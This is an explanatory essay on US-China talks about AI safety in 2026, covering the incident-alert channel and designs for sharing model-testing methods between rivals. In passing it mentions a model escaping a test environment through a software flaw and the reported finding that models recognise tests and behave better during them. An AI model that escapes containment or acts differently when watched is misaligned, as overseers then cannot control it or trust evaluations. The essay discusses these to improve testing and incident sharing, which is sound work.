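American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The current talks go back to President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

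The link to trade gives the talks senior attention, since Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead the trade negotiations, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could disrupt the talks. Trade officials would not know whether a test of deception was sound, so the exchange of research would depend on whom they brought.

Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's list of results calls it the AI Dialogue, according to People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers that name for the technology. Both governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views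 on risks and benefits, and neither mentions joint research. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said analysts valued the new working groups.

The AI risk alerts that the US and China have proposed would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw cybersecurity and crisis management as promising subjects for cooperation, and mistrust as the main obstacle.

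How much researchers gain from an alert will depend on what it contains. A message that a model has escaped from a test environment might prevent a panic, but other laboratories could learn little from it. If the message also described the software flaw the model used, the model's instructions and how its developer noticed the escape, other laboratories could check their own systems. The developer could share all of this without handing over the model.

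A Chinese commentary gives some idea of what Beijing wants. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the talks for 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI Dialogue Will Discuss in November"). It listed three subjects for the next round:

- a shared way of grading risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and what should happen if a country fails to report one
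- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI

According to the commentary, nobody can collect cases without reports, or see how the risks are changing without those cases. The channel therefore has a scientific purpose as well as a diplomatic one. This argument also fits Bucknall and colleagues' view that a common definition of an AI incident is among the safer things for rivals to work on.

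If governments share alerts about AI incidents only with each other, the alerts do not reach the researchers who could use them. A secret channel might even reduce publication if officials began to treat incidents as diplomatic matters. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to release a technical summary once the developer had fixed the problem, much as security researchers publish software flaws after a patch is ready.

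In November the talks came closer to an exchange of research. Before the Shenzhen summit, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to a Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". AsiaOne reported that Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither account of the meeting mentions an exchange of test methods.

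Both governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November, but neither appears to have published any results from it. In a 24 November article for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Designs that reveal less

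Researchers can cooperate before rival governments reach an agreement, because some forms of exchange reveal very little. The main designs for these exchanges differ in what each side must show and to whom.

| Design | What each side reveals | What it can keep private | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing in the open | Whatever it puts in the paper | Everything else | Authors or censors choose what appears |
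| Parallel replication | Its results on a model that both sides can download | Its own unreleased models | Says little about closed models |
| Neutral host | Its tests or model, to the host only | Both, from the rival | Both sides must trust the host |
| Shared methods without shared models | Its test procedure and an agreed summary of results | Its models and their answers | The rival cannot easily check the summary |

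Open publication needs no negotiation and already accounts for most of the exchange. It suits research on safeguards, dishonest behaviour by models and how to test them, but not instructions for making a weapon or methods of defeating safeguards that developers have not yet fixed, because criminals can read the paper too.

In a parallel replication, two teams run the same experiment separately on the same open-weight model. They could publish the plan first and exchange results on an agreed day. Each team could publish a hash of its results before the exchange, so that neither can adjust its figures after seeing the other's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. Each team reveals how well it can test a model, but nothing about its country's private models.

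This design would work well for testing the claim that models recognise tests and behave better during them. Chinese and Western groups have both reported the effect, studying it requires no weapons knowledge, and suitable models are free to download. If the results disagreed, the disagreement would be informative because both groups would have tested the same model, which rules out the model as the cause.

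Closed models are harder to test, but a neutral host could receive a confidential test from one country and access to a model from another, run the test and report the score. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it brought both sides together for the Consensus and helped lead joint testing. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private, which would reduce how much the host has to see.

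A host can be bound by one rival's laws even when it operates in a third country. NeurIPS, for example, applies American sanctions even when it meets in Sydney. An institute in Singapore that relied on American money or staff could face similar limits. It would need clear advice from both governments before accepting a model or a test from either.

Sharing methods without models comes closest to what Bessent described. Each country would run an agreed test on its own models before release and report only a summary, which can reveal very little. On a test with 100 questions, a total score has 101 possible values, so it conveys at most 6.7 bits of information (log₂ 101). A list of which questions the model got right can convey up to 100 bits. Publishing the model's answers would reveal far more, including techniques that a rival could copy.

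But a summary that reveals little is hard to check. A developer could report a false score, or test a weaker version of its model. Researchers are working on verifiable audits, which would prove that a reported score came from a particular model without disclosing the model. Methods for checking large models are still immature, so for now readers would have to rely partly on the developer's word.

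The two countries could share a procedure for testing models for dangerous skills while keeping their test questions private. They might agree on how many attempts a model gets, what tools it can use and how long it has, and then each write its own hacking or biology tasks. The scores would not be directly comparable, but a foreign reader would know that the evaluators had tried hard enough for a low score to be evidence that the model lacks the skill.

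American researchers with government grants have to consider whether even agreeing on a procedure counts as collaboration. Their safest course is to publish the full procedure, with the code and any harmless questions, and leave Chinese researchers to use it if they wish, as the British institute did with Inspect.
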